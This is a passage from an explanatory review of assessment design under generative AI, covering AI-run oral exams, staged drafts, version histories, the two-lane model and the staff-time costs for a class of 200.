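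Before this exchange, the three models gave identical marks on 29% of the criteria in the first class and 49% in the second. Afterwards, the figures were 74% and 86%. The models had seen each other's marks by then, so some of the agreement may reflect conformity, which Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge they can't rule out. The models could also agree on marks that were wrong.

Marking the AI oral exam cost less than a dollar per student, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the voice service. The lecturers estimate that each 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 if the class were too large for the subscription. Writing a new exam and its marking criteria took them four to eight hours. Students could take the exam anywhere and at any time within nine days, but had to record themselves. A student could still read answers from a screen outside the camera's view, so an AI oral exam in a supervised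 room would provide better evidence.

A larger trial of AI oral exams was in programming, so it offers only indirect evidence about writing. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system questioned 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel about code they had submitted. Their oral marks were almost uncorrelated with the quality of the code (−0.07) but moderately correlated with their average grades across the degree (0.42). This would fit with AI having made the code a poor guide to ability while the orals still measured it. It could also mean that the orals rewarded students who are good at exams in general. Students were sceptical at first but rated the AI exam more favourably after taking it twice.

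None of these three reports shows that students who expected an oral thought more carefully while doing the work.

### Drafts, portfolios and version histories

Instructors can also assess how students work. Students might submit a plan, a first draft and a final report, or collect a semester's work in a portfolio with notes on how it developed. *Agentivism* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a finished product is no longer enough evidence of learning. It recommends looking at how students revised their work and checked their sources, and at what they can later do with less help.

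Staged deadlines could give students a better reason to think than a single deadline. Students told MIT's committee that they were most tempted to use AI when they feared missing a deadline, and a draft due in week four leaves less to do in week eight. Staged deadlines also give students time to act on feedback, which is useful only if they can still make changes. If a lecturer points out that a draft plan ignores the cost of breaking leases, the student has to address that in the final report.

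Work submitted in stages is weaker as evidence of ability, because a chatbot can produce a rough plan, a clumsy first draft and a thoughtful note on what changed between them. Ansari therefore recommends pairing work done at home with an oral or supervised check. MIT's committee suggests having students write their early ideas by hand in class, which would at least give the lecturer a sample of their own reasoning to compare with the final version.

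Version histories, which word processors and coding platforms can record automatically, have limits similar to those of keystroke records. They can show that a report appeared in three minutes, but they can miss AI text that a student retypes. They can also make an innocent student look guilty, such as one who wrote the text in another program and pasted it in. According to MIT's committee, some students find the histories helpful for seeing how their ideas changed, which is a good reason to offer them but a weak reason to use them to decide misconduct cases.

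### Two lanes

The University of Sydney divides assessment into two lanes so that lecturers don't have to secure every assignment. In the secure lane, students work under supervision or take part in interactive orals. In the open lane, they may use AI. The university judges whether students have met a degree's goals across the whole programme, so it can use a few secure assessments to check abilities that students practise in many open ones.

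In a business course, the furniture report could go in the open lane and a supervised analysis of a new retailer in the secure lane. Writing the report then prepares students for the exam, and those who let AI do all of it risk failing that exam. This works only if the two tasks need the same skills and students realise it early. A multiple-choice exam on accounting terms would give them no reason to practise weighing options.

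According to Ansari's summary, Curtis considers the choice between banning AI and allowing all uses of it too stark. He wants a third option that permits limited AI use, with detectors as one of several sources of evidence for enforcing the limits. Ansari replies that limiting AI in unsupervised work only makes it less convenient to use unless the lecturer also checks what the student can do.

Curtis is probably right about learning, since a beginner may learn most by using AI for explanations and not for drafts, and a two-lane system offers no official way to require that. But in a middle lane, where students may use AI within a limit, a lecturer can't certify that they kept to it. The lecturer could get most of the middle lane's benefit by presenting the limit as advice on how to prepare for the secure assessment, explaining the reasons for it, and not marking students on whether they followed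 it.

### How few trials there are

None of the studies above randomly assigned students to different assessment formats and then tested their unaided thinking on a new problem. Ansari's review found many frameworks for assessment design but few tests of them. Of its 27 sources on design, 15 are conceptual and five are empirical studies. Most of the proposed designs have not even been tested for whether they make marks more valid, and Ansari's own nine-step guide to designing assessments is also untested. These counts are approximate because the review had a single coder, who used AI to extract and code the sources.

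The closest evidence comes from trials of teaching. The emails in Gallegos's trial and the requirement to give reasons in Tao and colleagues' trial changed what students did, but neither trial changed the form of assessment.

A lecturer with 200 students could fairly easily test whether expecting an oral improves students' thinking or the oral only reveals it. At the start of term, the lecturer would tell 100 randomly chosen students that they will have to defend their report in a ten-minute oral. The other 100 would write the same report without one. Before the orals, everyone would analyse a new case under supervision. If the first group did better, expecting an oral would have improved their thinking. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD. Smaller effects are quite plausible, so several universities would need to combine their classes to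 detect them reliably.

### Staff time for a class of 200

The table compares three formats that a lecturer could add to the furniture report. It shows only the work added to the 50 hours it takes to mark 200 reports at 15 minutes each. The marking times are assumptions, and the totals leave out the time spent writing questions and arranging rooms.

| Added format | Calculation | Extra staff hours |
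|---|---|---:|
| Ten-minute oral about the report | 200 × 10 minutes of talking (33 hours), plus 5 minutes each to prepare and record a mark (17 hours) | 50 |
| One-hour supervised analysis of a new case | 4 invigilators × 1.5 hours (6 hours), plus 10 minutes of marking each (33 hours) | 39 |
| Feedback on two staged drafts | 200 × 2 drafts × 10 minutes | 67 |

The oral exam takes less time than it is reputed to, although a second examiner would add at least another 33 hours. The supervised analysis takes the least time and gives the best evidence of what students can do alone with a new problem. Feedback on drafts takes the most time and gives the least evidence of ability, but students may learn more from it than from either of the others. A lecturer could recover some of that time by marking the final report more briefly.

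If 50 hours is too much, a lecturer could tell all students to prepare for an oral and then pick 40 at random. At 15 minutes each, including preparation, that takes ten hours. Every student has a reason to understand their report, but the lecturer learns about only a fifth of the class, and a student who loses marks in an oral could fairly complain that classmates did not have to take one. The complaint is weaker if many courses do the same, since about 89% of students would face at least one oral over a degree with ten such courses.
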